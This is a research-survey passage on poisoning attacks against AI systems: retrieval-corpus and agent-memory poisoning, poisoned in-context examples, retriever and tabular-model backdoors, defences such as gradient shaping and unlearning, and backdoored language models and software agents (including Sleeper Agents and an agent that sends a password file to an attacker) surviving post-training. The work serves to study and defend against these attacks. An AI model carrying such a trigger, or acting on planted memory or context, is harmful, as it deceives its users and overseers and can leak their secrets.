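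Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, do call the attack data poisoning and give it a formal definition. The attacker adds a set of documents P to the corpus B. For a chosen question q\*, the attack succeeds if

R(q\*, B ∪ P) ∩ P ≠ ∅

Under this definition, an attack succeeds if the retriever selects at least one planted document. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the model's output separately, as part of the attacker's goals. By this standard, the texts in Zou and colleagues' experiment that only repeated the question were a complete success, although they changed only 3% of the answers on Natural Questions. A definition that also required the model to give the attacker's answer would match the reported success rates better.

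The second definition adds a trigger. The attacker chooses a set of words that are common in questions about some topic. The system treats questions without these words normally. When a question contains one, the attacker wants the embedding of a planted document to be as similar as possible to the question's embedding. In practice, the attacker must plant the document before the question arrives, so it has to be similar to many likely questions at once. The definition, read literally, instead has the attacker fit the document to a question that has already arrived.

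The condition "q contains a word from T" is a predicate on inputs, like the one Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used to define backdoors. The system as a whole therefore has a backdoor, but the language model has none, because without the planted document it treats the same question like any other. As with the patch in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, whether the model has a backdoor depends on what one counts as part of the model.

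Because the triggers are common words, ordinary users will set off the attack without the attacker's help, as with the name in a film review. Attacks on corpora vary in reach, as attacks on training data do. Each of Zou and colleagues' texts targets one question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BadRAG, which ties planted passages to natural triggers, and AGGD, which searches for a passage that the retriever will select for unseen questions on almost any subject.

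### Where NIST puts these attacks

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues limits its poisoning category to the training stage, so it classifies attacks on a retrieval corpus as indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, a third party hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The taxonomy lists "knowledge base poisoning" as one technique, with Zou and colleagues' attack as an example. Indirect prompt injection requires what NIST calls resource control, not training data control.

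This classification gives the attack a name containing "poisoning" but places it outside the poisoning category. The placement makes sense for the attack's timing and the access it requires, but is less convincing for its content. NIST explains indirect prompt injection by noting that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, which lets an attacker pass off one as the other. Zou and colleagues' planted texts contain no instructions, only false data that the model uses as data.

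### False claims and planted instructions

Several groups distinguish corpus poisoning from prompt injection by whether the text makes a false claim or gives an instruction. Bin Munir and colleagues write that their payloads "encode a false fact, not an instruction", and Lu and colleagues describe their document as declarative misinformation. Zou and colleagues compared the two directly, using prompt-injection texts that told the model to output the false answer whenever someone asked the question. As the table above shows, these did worse than the two-part texts on all three question sets, though the gap was small on HotpotQA. On the other two sets, the instructions were also less likely to be retrieved, so the comparison does not show that models are more likely to give a false answer when a text states it as fact than when a text tells them to give it.

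An attack can be both corpus poisoning and prompt injection, because the first term refers to where the attacker puts the text and the second to what the text does. Phantom, for example, plants a document containing malicious commands in a corpus. Xu and colleagues classify it as knowledge poisoning in their survey, because the attacker acts first on the corpus, but they mention it again under attacks that exploit retrieved context.

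| | The text stays in a store that the system searches | The model meets the text once |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Corpus poisoning only, as in *PoisonedRAG* and *ToxicRAG* | Misinformation in the input, which has no settled name |
| Instruction | Corpus poisoning and prompt injection, as in Phantom | Prompt injection only, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward private messages |

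Some texts are hard to place in either row. A statement that an older answer is obsolete is a claim about the world, but it also works as an instruction to disregard the retrieved sources that give that answer. A filter that looks for commands would probably let it through.

### Backdoors in the retriever

The retriever is a trained model with weights φ, so an attacker can poison it in the ordinary sense, by tampering with its training data. Developers typically train a retriever on questions paired with relevant texts. If an attacker adds pairs that match questions containing a trigger with a passage the attacker chose, the retriever may learn to fetch that passage whenever the trigger appears.

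Such an attack changes the question's embedding instead of the document's, so the planted text no longer has to resemble the question. In the two-number example, a cooking recipe at (−1, 1) scores only 1 for the question about OpenAI, too low to be selected. With a trigger word added, a backdoored retriever could give the question the embedding (−5, 1). The recipe then scores 6 and the page about OpenAI scores −6.

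TrojanRAG is the best-known attack of this type. According to Xu and colleagues, it combines a compromised retriever with poisoned context. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from corpus poisoning because it targets the retriever itself and requires greater access. Under the definitions used here, tampering with a retriever's training pairs is data poisoning, which creates a backdoor in the retriever but leaves the language model's weights clean. Neither of the two objections to the word "poisoning" applies to this attack, because the retriever's weights change and it still responds to the trigger after the planted passages are deleted, so an attacker can plant new ones.

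Papers do not always distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues classify TrojanRAG as retrieval manipulation and *Backdoored Retrievers* as knowledge poisoning, although both attacks plant their association while the retriever is being fine-tuned. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists retriever backdoors among "system-level attacks" on RAG, alongside documents that make a system refuse to answer. Classifying attacks by which of B, φ and θ the attacker changed would separate these cases more reliably.

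An attack that changes only the remaining symbol, x, is ordinary evasion. GGPP, another attack in Xu and colleagues' survey, adds computed words to a question so that an unmodified retriever fetches false documents. The attacker alters only that question, so the next user's search is unaffected.

### Agent memory

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results. Many agents keep a memory of past tasks and search it when they get a new one. This memory is a kind of retrieval corpus that the agent writes itself.

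*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on agent memories and ordinary knowledge bases. The attacker plants malicious records and computes a trigger that, when added to a request, moves the request's embedding into a small region that normal requests do not occupy. The retriever then selects the planted records. The researchers tested the attack on three agents without training any model.

The agent as a whole behaves as if it had a backdoor, but the attacker computes the trigger to suit the retriever's fixed weights. TrojanRAG instead changes the retriever so that it responds to the trigger. Universal perturbations and backdoors in image classifiers differ in the same way.

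In *AgentPoison* the attacker still has to get records into the store. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, considers an attacker who never writes to the memory. The attacker controls only a tool result in one session, such as a web page the agent visits, and leaves the user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results alone. If M is the memory and τ the full record of a session, the agent updates its memory after session t by

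Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

U stands for whatever the memory software does, which may include extracting facts and merging them with older ones. Before the next session, the agent searches Mₜ for anything relevant to the new request. The poisoned tool result is part of τ, so U can copy it into memory, and later sessions can retrieve it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one website falsely states that a hotel chain now accepts payment only through another address. The agent saves this in its memory. A month later, the user asks it to book a room, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the money to that address, even if the website has since disappeared.

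The arguments about corpora apply differently to agent memory. The attacker plants the content before the request it affects, and the content persists. A shared memory spreads the damage to many users, while a private one limits it to the later sessions of a single user, who is still not the attacker. The language model's weights stay fixed in both cases.

However, the objection about deletion is much weaker. Deleting the web page doesn't help once the agent has taken its note. Deleting the note works only if the operator can find it. By then, U may have merged it with genuine records, or the agent may have acted on it and stored the results as new memories. *MemoryDojo* therefore treats the effects as cumulative.

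Memory poisoning is also closer to data poisoning in form. The memory update Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) corresponds to training, θ = A(D), because in both a procedure the attacker does not control turns experience into something the system keeps and relies on. Corrupted demonstrations in a prompt skip this step and go straight into the input. If poisoning means corrupting what a system learns, the term fits attacks on an agent's memory better than attacks on a fixed collection of documents.

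A tool result containing an instruction can be two attacks at once: it is an indirect prompt injection if the agent obeys the instruction immediately, and it also poisons the agent's memory for later sessions if the agent stores the instruction. Vassilev and colleagues mention that agents may have memory, but they don't separately name attacks on it in their short discussion of agents. Xu and colleagues put *AgentPoison* in the same class as *PoisonedRAG*, along with two other attacks on memory, MINJA and MemoryGraft. None of these attacks changes θ by itself, but, as with logged chats, the false note about the hotel becomes data poisoning if a developer later fine-tunes the model on the agent's saved sessions.

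## Poisoned in-context examples

Suppose the nearest-mean classifier stores no means. The user sends a table of labelled examples along with each number to be classified. The program computes the mean of each class from the table, returns the label of the class whose mean is nearer to the number, and discards the table. Nobody trains this program, and its code never changes.

If the table has ten rows at 0 labelled A and ten rows at 10 labelled B, the program assigns 6 to B. An attacker who adds two rows at 20 labelled A changes the answer to A. The arithmetic is the same as with two poisoned training points, although this program has no training stage to attack. A trained classifier keeps misclassifying 6 until someone retrains it, while this program classifies it correctly again as soon as a query arrives with a clean table.

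In-context learning lets a model with fixed weights infer a task from examples in its input. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German; Isaac Newton was English", followed by "Thomas Edison was". A language model continues with "American", although nobody has told it that the task is to name nationalities. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as a loop within a loop. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets the weights, and the inner loop is the model's adaptation to the examples at inference. Context poisoning corrupts those examples.

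### Poisoned tables of network traffic

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are the closest real counterparts to the thought experiment. Their developers train them mostly on synthetic tables. A user then supplies some labelled rows and a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label without further training.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that one version of TabICL behaves much like a nearest-mean classifier. The researchers averaged the model's internal representations of the rows in each class and assigned each new row to the nearest average. This rule was 85.4% accurate over 49 datasets, compared with 86.4% for the model. TabPFN behaves more like a vote in which the rows it treats as most similar to the new row count most.

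Nassiri and colleagues attacked both models in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, using two datasets for detecting network intrusions. CIC-IDS2017 contains records of ordinary and malicious traffic, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, some infected with malware. In each trial, the model received 2,000 labelled rows as context, half benign and half malicious, and classified 1,000 others. The results are averages of five trials.

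To plant a backdoor, they set a few measurements in some context rows to 10, when most values lie within a few units of 0, and labelled those rows benign. They then gave malicious test rows the same extreme values. They also tried two weaker attacks. In one, they relabelled malicious rows as benign without adding a trigger. In the other, they only chose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, favouring rows that closely resembled the opposite class.

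| Attack and measure | TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | TabICL, N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 triggered rows: triggered attacks called benign | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Label flipping at 20%: accuracy on clean rows | 98.9% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Choosing 20% of the context: accuracy on clean rows | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Ten rows, just 0.5% of the context, gave the attacker almost complete control over triggered inputs. Label flipping did little harm to either model on CIC-IDS2017 at 5% or 10%. Even at 20% it seriously affected only TabICL, whose accuracy varied widely between trials. Label flipping was probably less effective because flipped rows compete with many genuine malicious rows like them, whereas no clean row combines the trigger's extreme value with a different label.

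Choosing among genuine rows had no systematic effect, even on the 10% of test rows that were hardest to classify. Nassiri and colleagues caution that this result applies only to their way of choosing rows. In other settings, Shumailov and colleagues showed with their batch replacement attack that choosing among genuine examples can be enough for an attack.

In a separate test, the researchers left the context clean and altered the row to be classified, which is ordinary evasion. They trained a substitute network to imitate each model, used it to compute harmful changes, and compared these with random noise of the same size. On N-BaIoT, the computed changes fooled TabPFN-2.5 up to 54.3 percentage points more often than noise did. For XGBoost, a conventional model made of decision trees, the largest gap was 52.0 points. On CIC-IDS2017, TabICL's gap almost vanished at the largest change size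 because noise alone fooled it nearly as often. The attacker could change any measurement, so some altered rows may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

The context can also help defend against evasion. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani et al., 2025) describes a form of adversarial training that gradually replaces context rows with adversarially altered ones, which made the models more robust without updating their weights.

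### What the XGBoost control shows

Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on the clean version of the same 2,000 rows as a control. It classified none of the triggered attacks as benign, however many rows were poisoned in the other version. The trigger alone therefore does not make an attack look benign to XGBoost, which supports the view that the backdoor works through the context. The result doesn't show whether XGBoost would resist the backdoor if it were trained on the poisoned rows. Earlier researchers whom they cite had backdoored XGBoost by poisoning its training data.

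*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) makes the missing comparison with conventional models, but for a different attack that has no trigger. On 30 datasets, Alparslan picked rows that the foundation models classified correctly. For each one, he replaced one context row with an exact copy of the picked row, but with the wrong label. He then trained three conventional models on the same poisoned tables.

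| Model | How it uses the table | Correct predictions changed by one false copy |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | As context | 53% |
| TabPFN | As context | 65% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | For training | 98.7% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | For training | 52% |
| Logistic regression (one weight per column) | For training | 1.8% |

Copies with the right label changed almost nothing, so the false label caused the errors. Three copies with a false label changed over 90% of the predictions of both tabular foundation models, while their performance on other rows stayed almost the same. Alparslan concludes that what is new about these models is "not the kind of vulnerability but the timing". The figures can't be used to rank the models in general, because he chose datasets on which TabICL and TabPFN perform well.

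Models that learn in context may have weaknesses of their own. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the rows closest on average to all the others. This did more harm to TabICL and TabPFN than to a conventional neural network trained on the same corrupted rows, although the loss was under 4 percentage points. Other corruptions, such as mislabelled rows near the boundary between classes, hurt the conventional network at least as much.

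Alparslan's measurements also show where the thought experiment is too simple. In the nearest-mean classifier, false rows work by moving a class mean. In TabICL, a false copy hardly moved the class averages but turned the model's representation of the query towards the wrong class. In TabPFN's vote, a single false copy received only 31% of the weight on average when it changed the prediction. It also changed how the model used the genuine rows, raising the share of those in the wrong class from 11% to 45%, which supplied the rest of the majority.

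### Poisoned demonstrations in language models

The examples in a language model's prompt are usually called demonstrations. He et al. studied an attacker who can alter part of the pool from which an application randomly draws demonstrations, but who knows neither the user's question nor the model. Most data poisoning attacks are designed to exploit a training loss, but in-context learning has no explicit one, so He et al. looked for small changes to the text that would shift the model's internal signals at every layer as much as possible. They replaced up to five words with synonyms, replaced up to five characters, or added up to five tokens at the end, and kept the labels correct.

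The table shows accuracy at deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, with five demonstrations per prompt.

| Demonstrations | Llama2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Random labels | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Synonyms chosen by the attacker | 18.5% | 81.5% |

The synonyms used against GPT-4 came from an attack computed on Llama2-7B, which may partly explain why they worked less well. Llama2-7B's accuracy of 18.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the poison probably did more than hide the task. It may often have made the model output something that was neither label. These results assume that the attacker altered the whole pool of demonstrations. When the attacker altered only 10% of it, accuracy fell by just over 7%. At that rate, about 41% of prompts with five randomly drawn demonstrations would include at least one poisoned demonstration.

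More surprisingly, random labels lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points, though they would reduce a nearest-mean classifier to guessing. The model presumably learned in training what a favourable review looks like, and needs the demonstrations mainly to identify the task and the form of the answer. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites earlier research that found the same tolerance for shuffled labels. But on a dataset of emotions in Twitter messages, random labels lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy from 73.1% to 43.6%.

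Demonstrations can also carry a backdoor. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes ICLAttack, which puts a trigger in the demonstrations so that the model learns by analogy, without fine-tuning, to associate the trigger with the attacker's answer. The labels can all be correct, in which case the attack is clean-label poisoning with a trigger. *BadChain* (2024) extends the idea to demonstrations that spell out reasoning step by step. Its attack worked on four language models and six sets of reasoning problems, without access to the training data or the models' internals.

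In both cases, the backdoor depends on the model and the prompt together. With clean demonstrations, a model with the same weights does not respond to the trigger in this way, much as the network in *PatchBackdoor* did not respond to a toy car when the attacker's patch was absent.

The damage can outlast the prompt if the model's output is a program. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack in which a few poisoned examples cause a language model to write faulty code for robots and other physical agents. Certain words and visual cues trigger the attack. Replacing the poisoned examples would protect code written later, but would not repair a program that a robot already runs.

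### Whether in-context learning is learning

Zhao and colleagues include attacks on demonstrations in their survey of data poisoning, though they note that these attacks act at inference and leave the weights unchanged. The argument for including them is that poisoning means corrupting what a system learns from, and a model learns from its demonstrations.

There is a precedent in few-shot learners, which adapt to a new task from a handful of labelled images, called the support set. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020) treated corrupted support images as data poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) studied systems in which a trained network g turns the support set S into parameters ψ = g(S), and a classifier then computes f(x, ψ) for a query x. It called a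 change to x evasion and a change to S poisoning, even though g had finished its own training. The term fits these systems well because ψ is separate from any one query and can be used for all later ones. A language model answers a question from its demonstrations without producing new parameters.

Some researchers have argued that a language model's calculation amounts to training anyway. The best-known case is *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by von Oswald and colleagues. A one-weight model shows the idea. Suppose w starts at 0 and the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. The slopes of the squared error are −4 and −16, so a step of size 0.1 against their sum raises w to 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 6. The same answer comes from comparing the query with each example, without ever computing w:

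0.2 · (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 6

Each term in the sum multiplies an example's label by its x and by the query. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention layers that compare parts of the input with one another. A simplified attention layer can compute this sum. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make the layer do this, and found that training on simple regression tasks produced much the same solution.

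Both calculations give 0 if an attacker changes the second label from 4 to −1, and 30 if the attacker changes it to 24. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that replacing a single example can force a one-layer transformer of this simplified kind to output any number. The researchers attribute the weakness to the algorithm the network learned, one step of gradient descent, which has no way to discard outliers.

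The evidence is weaker for more realistic models. Anwar and colleagues tried the same attacks on transformers built like GPT-2. The attacks increased the models' errors but did not produce the attacker's chosen output, which suggests that these models do something other than a single gradient step. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, so even otherwise identical models may learn from examples in different ways.

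*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises further objections. Much of the evidence comes from networks trained specifically to solve regression problems in context, whereas language models learn to predict text. The hand-built solutions require far more near-zero weights than LLaMa-7B has. The order of demonstrations also affects a language model's answer, but a gradient step computed on all examples at once is the same in any order. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a different method that takes into account the loss's curvature as well as its slope.

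These are good objections to equating in-context learning with gradient descent, but they don't show that in-context learning isn't learning. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't use gradient descent either, and corrupting its stored examples is still data poisoning.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an equivalence that does not depend on gradient descent. In the notation used here, it has the form

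f(θ, C, x) = f(θ + Δ, ∅, x)

The model's output with the context C is the same as its output without context (∅) but with its weights changed by Δ, where Δ depends on the query. Suppose a layer with a weight of 2 receives a signal of 1 without the context and 3 with it. Its output with the context is 6. To produce the same output without the context, the layer would need a weight of 6, so Δ is 4. For another query, the context might raise the signal from 2 to 3. The output with the context is again 6, but the layer would need a weight of only 3 to match it without the context, so Δ is 1.

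Changing the context is still different from changing θ, despite this equivalence, because the computer never calculates or stores Δ, which differs from query to query. Dherin and colleagues also note that the equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained model. If it made context poisoning a training-time attack, it would do the same for every other change to a prompt, including an instruction or a jailbreak.

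A model's response to false examples is better evidence of learning. In Alparslan's experiments, the predictions followed the label on the copy, and more copies had a stronger effect. The predictions never followed a single false copy when the table also contained a genuine duplicate with the correct label. He describes this as sound inference from forged evidence. "Poisoning" is a reasonable word for forging the evidence, although the attack takes place at inference time. The random-label results suggest that the word fits tabular models better than language models, which can often do a familiar task despite false labels.

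Official definitions do not settle whether this attack counts as poisoning. Alparslan classes his attack as targeted poisoning under the NIST taxonomy, with the context taking the place of training data, but NIST confines poisoning to the training stage. He also points out that the EU AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's parameters, and input data as data on which the finished system bases its output. By those definitions, a context table looks more like input data, even though the model learns from the examples in it.

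### Who supplies the examples

The same false demonstration can be part of different attacks, depending on who put it in the prompt. The case closest to data poisoning is a third party corrupting a shared source of examples, as in He and colleagues' experiments. The attacker does not alter the question, and other users get the wrong answers.

The resemblance to data poisoning also depends on how the system uses the source. Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which the operator sets once and uses for every prediction, from a live context, which the model reads from a table that people are still updating. An attacker has to corrupt a frozen context in advance, as with a training set. A false row in a live context takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

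An application's developer can also supply poisoned examples, for instance in the instructions sent with every user's question. A dishonest developer could include demonstrations that link a product's name to a favourable answer. The users are then in the same position as people who download a model from a dishonest publisher, except that the fault is in the prompt rather than the weights. An honest developer who copies poisoned demonstrations from a malicious website is also a victim.

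When users write both the demonstrations and the question, and only their own answer is affected, the attack is ordinary input manipulation. For example, someone who fills a prompt with invented examples of a chatbot answering forbidden questions is attempting a jailbreak. The attacker controls both C and x, so mathematically they are a single input, as in evasion. Anwar and colleagues distinguish hijacking, where the attacker wants a specific output, from jailbreaking, where the attacker wants any unsafe output. That distinction doesn't depend on who wrote the examples, so a hijacking attack can be either context poisoning or ordinary input manipulation.

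An attack can be context poisoning even when the attacker's own query gets the wrong answer. Alparslan considers someone who records past cases and also submits an application of their own. Suppose a bank employee applies for a loan and adds a false record to the bank's table, identical to the application but marked as repaid, and the model then approves the loan. This is context poisoning because everything in the application is true and the false information is in records that the bank trusts. If the bank instead let applicants attach their own tables of past loans, a false table would be no different from a false statement on the application form.

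| Who supplies the false examples | Whose query gets the wrong answer | What the attack most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| A third party with access to a shared source | Other people's | Data poisoning |
| The application's developer | The application's users' | A poisoned model from a dishonest publisher |
| An employee with access to the bank's records | The employee's own | Targeted data poisoning |
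| A user, in the same prompt as the question | The user's own | Evasion or a jailbreak |

The last case can change if several people share one chat with a language model. False examples that one person writes for a single question stay in the context when a colleague asks the next one. The colleague has altered nothing, so for them the examples are poisoned context.

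## What each kind of attack means for detection and repair

A defender who knows what the attacker altered knows where to look and what to repair. For example, a bank that finds a false record in its model's context table only has to delete it, but if the bank has trained the model on that record, it also has to repair the weights.

| What the attacker altered | What a defender can inspect | What removes the effect | A measure that would miss it |
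|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The stored examples and where they came from | Retraining from scratch without any of the poison | Reviewing the training code |
| Updates in federated learning | The updates, but usually not the data behind them | Going back to a saved model and excluding the attacker | Checking the server's own data |
| Weights | The weight file, compared with a trusted copy | Reloading a clean copy | Checking the training data |
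| Training code | The source code and the libraries it uses | Correcting the code, then retraining | Replacing the dataset |
| Retrieval corpus | The documents and their edit history | Deleting the false documents | Replacing the language model |
| Context | The examples in the prompt or table | Supplying clean examples | Retraining the model |
| Query | The input itself | Rejecting the input, since the model is unchanged | Cleaning the training data |

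A backdoor can come from any of the routes in the first four rows, and inspecting the model may not show which one. A developer whose model misreads signs that have a yellow square on them therefore has to check each route separately.

### The same backdoor through data and through code

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for a defence that would work against many kinds of data poisoning. They found that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are larger than those of clean examples and point in a different direction. Gradient shaping limits the effect of both differences. They tested it with a training method from privacy research that caps each example's gradient at a fixed size S and then adds random noise.

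Suppose nine clean examples in a batch each give a slope of −8 and one poisoned example gives +800. The average is +72.8, so the model moves the wrong way. With S = 10, the poisoned slope shrinks to +10 and the average becomes −6.2, which has the right sign.

In the experiments, this defence halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. It failed against one strong indiscriminate attack, which the researchers considered unrealistic. They assumed that the attacker could not alter the training procedure.

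Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested what happens without that assumption. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier with gradient shaping, using S = 10 and a little noise. This countered a backdoor made by poisoning 1% of the training data, but a backdoor made through malicious loss code still worked 99% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 66% in both cases.

Gradient shaping works by limiting outliers, but the malicious code produces none. The code adds the backdoor's loss to every batch, so every gradient helps plant the backdoor. If the code changed all ten slopes in the example from −8 to +8, capping their size at 10 would have no effect.

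The two attacks also differed in scale, with one affecting 1% of the examples and the other every batch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect malicious code to be easier to counter if it attacks only some batches. Someone who poisoned most of a dataset might also get past the defence, but few attackers control that much of the data, whereas one altered function can reach every batch.

Some other defences detect poisoned training examples by the unusual internal signals they produce in the model. These defences fail here because the stored examples are clean. Comparing the suspect model with one trained on trusted data also fails if the same code trains both.

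Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the code's behaviour instead. Training software records the operations that lead to the loss in a computational graph. An extra loss term requires running the model an extra time, which changes this graph. An expert could approve the correct graph in advance, and the software could compare it with the actual one at every training step. This defence assumes the attacker can change only the loss code. It would also miss the 1% of poisoned images that gradient shaping countered, because poisoned images go through the same operations as clean ones.

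### What a robustness certificate covers

A defence that concerns only the finished model's answers can work whether the attacker poisoned the data, the code or the weights. One such defence is certified robustness, a proof that changing an input by up to a certain amount will not change the model's answer. Researchers developed it against evasion, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that it also protects against backdoors that work like universal perturbations. If a certificate covers any change to nine pixels of an image, adding a nine-pixel trigger to that image cannot change the answer.

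A guarantee against changes up to size r does not cover a trigger larger than r. For example, the poisoned nearest-mean classifier outputs A when x < 4.33 + 0.6t. The clean input (10, 0) is 4.86 from this boundary, so one could correctly certify the answer B against any smaller change. Setting t to 30 still activates the backdoor and changes the answer to A.

Physical triggers usually fall outside the guarantee because placing an object such as a toy in a scene changes many pixels by a large amount. Semantic triggers raise a further problem because they are already in the input. Suppose a backdoored model misclassifies green cars. A photograph of a green car differs from the same photograph with a red car in too many pixels for the certificate to cover both. The certificate may then guarantee only that slightly altered photographs of the green car get the same wrong answer.

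Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat semantic triggers in general as impossible to certify against. A short name in a film review is arguably an exception, because a certificate that held for any two changed words would cover adding or removing a two-word name.

A larger r is not always better. A small change, such as adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1, can turn the digit into a 7, and the model's answer should change too. A certificate for one measure of a change's size also gives no guarantee against an attacker who uses a different measure.

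### Whether unlearning removes poison

Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning uses less by adjusting the existing model to behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on film reviews. The conditions were favourable, since each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method matched retraining against every attack.

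The best repair method depended on the kind of poisoning. An image classifier was 69.62% accurate when 2.5% of its training set, or 1,250 images, had been poisoned to lower overall accuracy. Further training on only the clean images raised its accuracy to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% achieved by retraining. The same method usually failed against targeted poisoning. Gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse the effect of training on the poison, helped against targeted poisoning of the image classifier, but it reduced the classifier to random guessing when the poison was designed to lower overall accuracy.

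The usual check on unlearning, which tests whether the model's loss on a deleted example is still suspiciously low, can also be misleading. Most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter check, in which they added random noise to some training examples and recorded it. After unlearning, the model's gradients were still correlated with that noise.

They suggest two reasons why poison is hard to remove. It shifts the weights further than the same number of clean examples would, and it shifts them in directions that clean data hardly affects. Their evidence comes from simple linear models, but a small example shows why the second reason is plausible for backdoors. Suppose a model's answer is w·x + v·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The slope of the squared error for v is

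2·(w·x + v·t − y)·t

Suppose a model outputs wx + vt, where t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If w = 1 and an attacker has set v to −1, the input x = 1 gives the correct answer, 1, without the trigger and 0 with it. Training on clean data never changes v, because t is 0 and the slope of the squared error with respect to v is therefore 0. Training on the triggered input with the correct answer gives a slope of −2, so a step of size 0.1 raises v to −0.8. Repairing this model by training therefore requires examples that contain the trigger.

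Defenders seldom have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining then restores the backdoor, because the new model learns from the remaining poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that retraining failed even when 80% of the manipulated examples had been identified and the attacker had manipulated only 1% of the data. Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can backdoor a language model helps explain this. If an attacker plants 2,000 such documents and the developer finds 80% of them, the 400 that remain are still more than 250.

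Some methods can do better than retraining when the defender has identified only some of the poison. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for other data. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. The method was also one of the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success does not carry over to poisoning in general. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that results varied greatly with the attack's type and setting.

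### Whether backdoors survive further training

The *BadEdit* backdoors largely survived fine-tuning on clean data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied language models that inserted security flaws into code when a trigger was present. The backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning in which the model was rewarded for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through two stages of ordinary training. They used agents that fix software, and the backdoor made the agent try to send a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The developer first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 records of successful, harmless work, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving more tasks. The table gives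 the attack success rate at each stage.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary backdoor, at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, while reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Their explanation uses the gradients of two losses. Let g be the gradient of the developer's loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor's loss, L_b, which is low when the backdoor works. After one small training step of size η, the backdoor's loss is approximately

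L_b(θ) − η·(g_b · g)

The backdoor weakens if the product g_b · g is negative, strengthens if it is positive and stays about the same if it is zero. To make the strengthened version, the attacker trained the model further before release to make the backdoor stronger and this product more favourable. The attacker had similar tasks to train on, but not the developer's own data.

The result for the largest model is less worrying than it looks in the table, because a developer who compared the model with the original would probably notice that something was wrong. Planting the ordinary backdoor reduced the share of tasks the model solved in a standard software benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the developer's training did not restore its performance.

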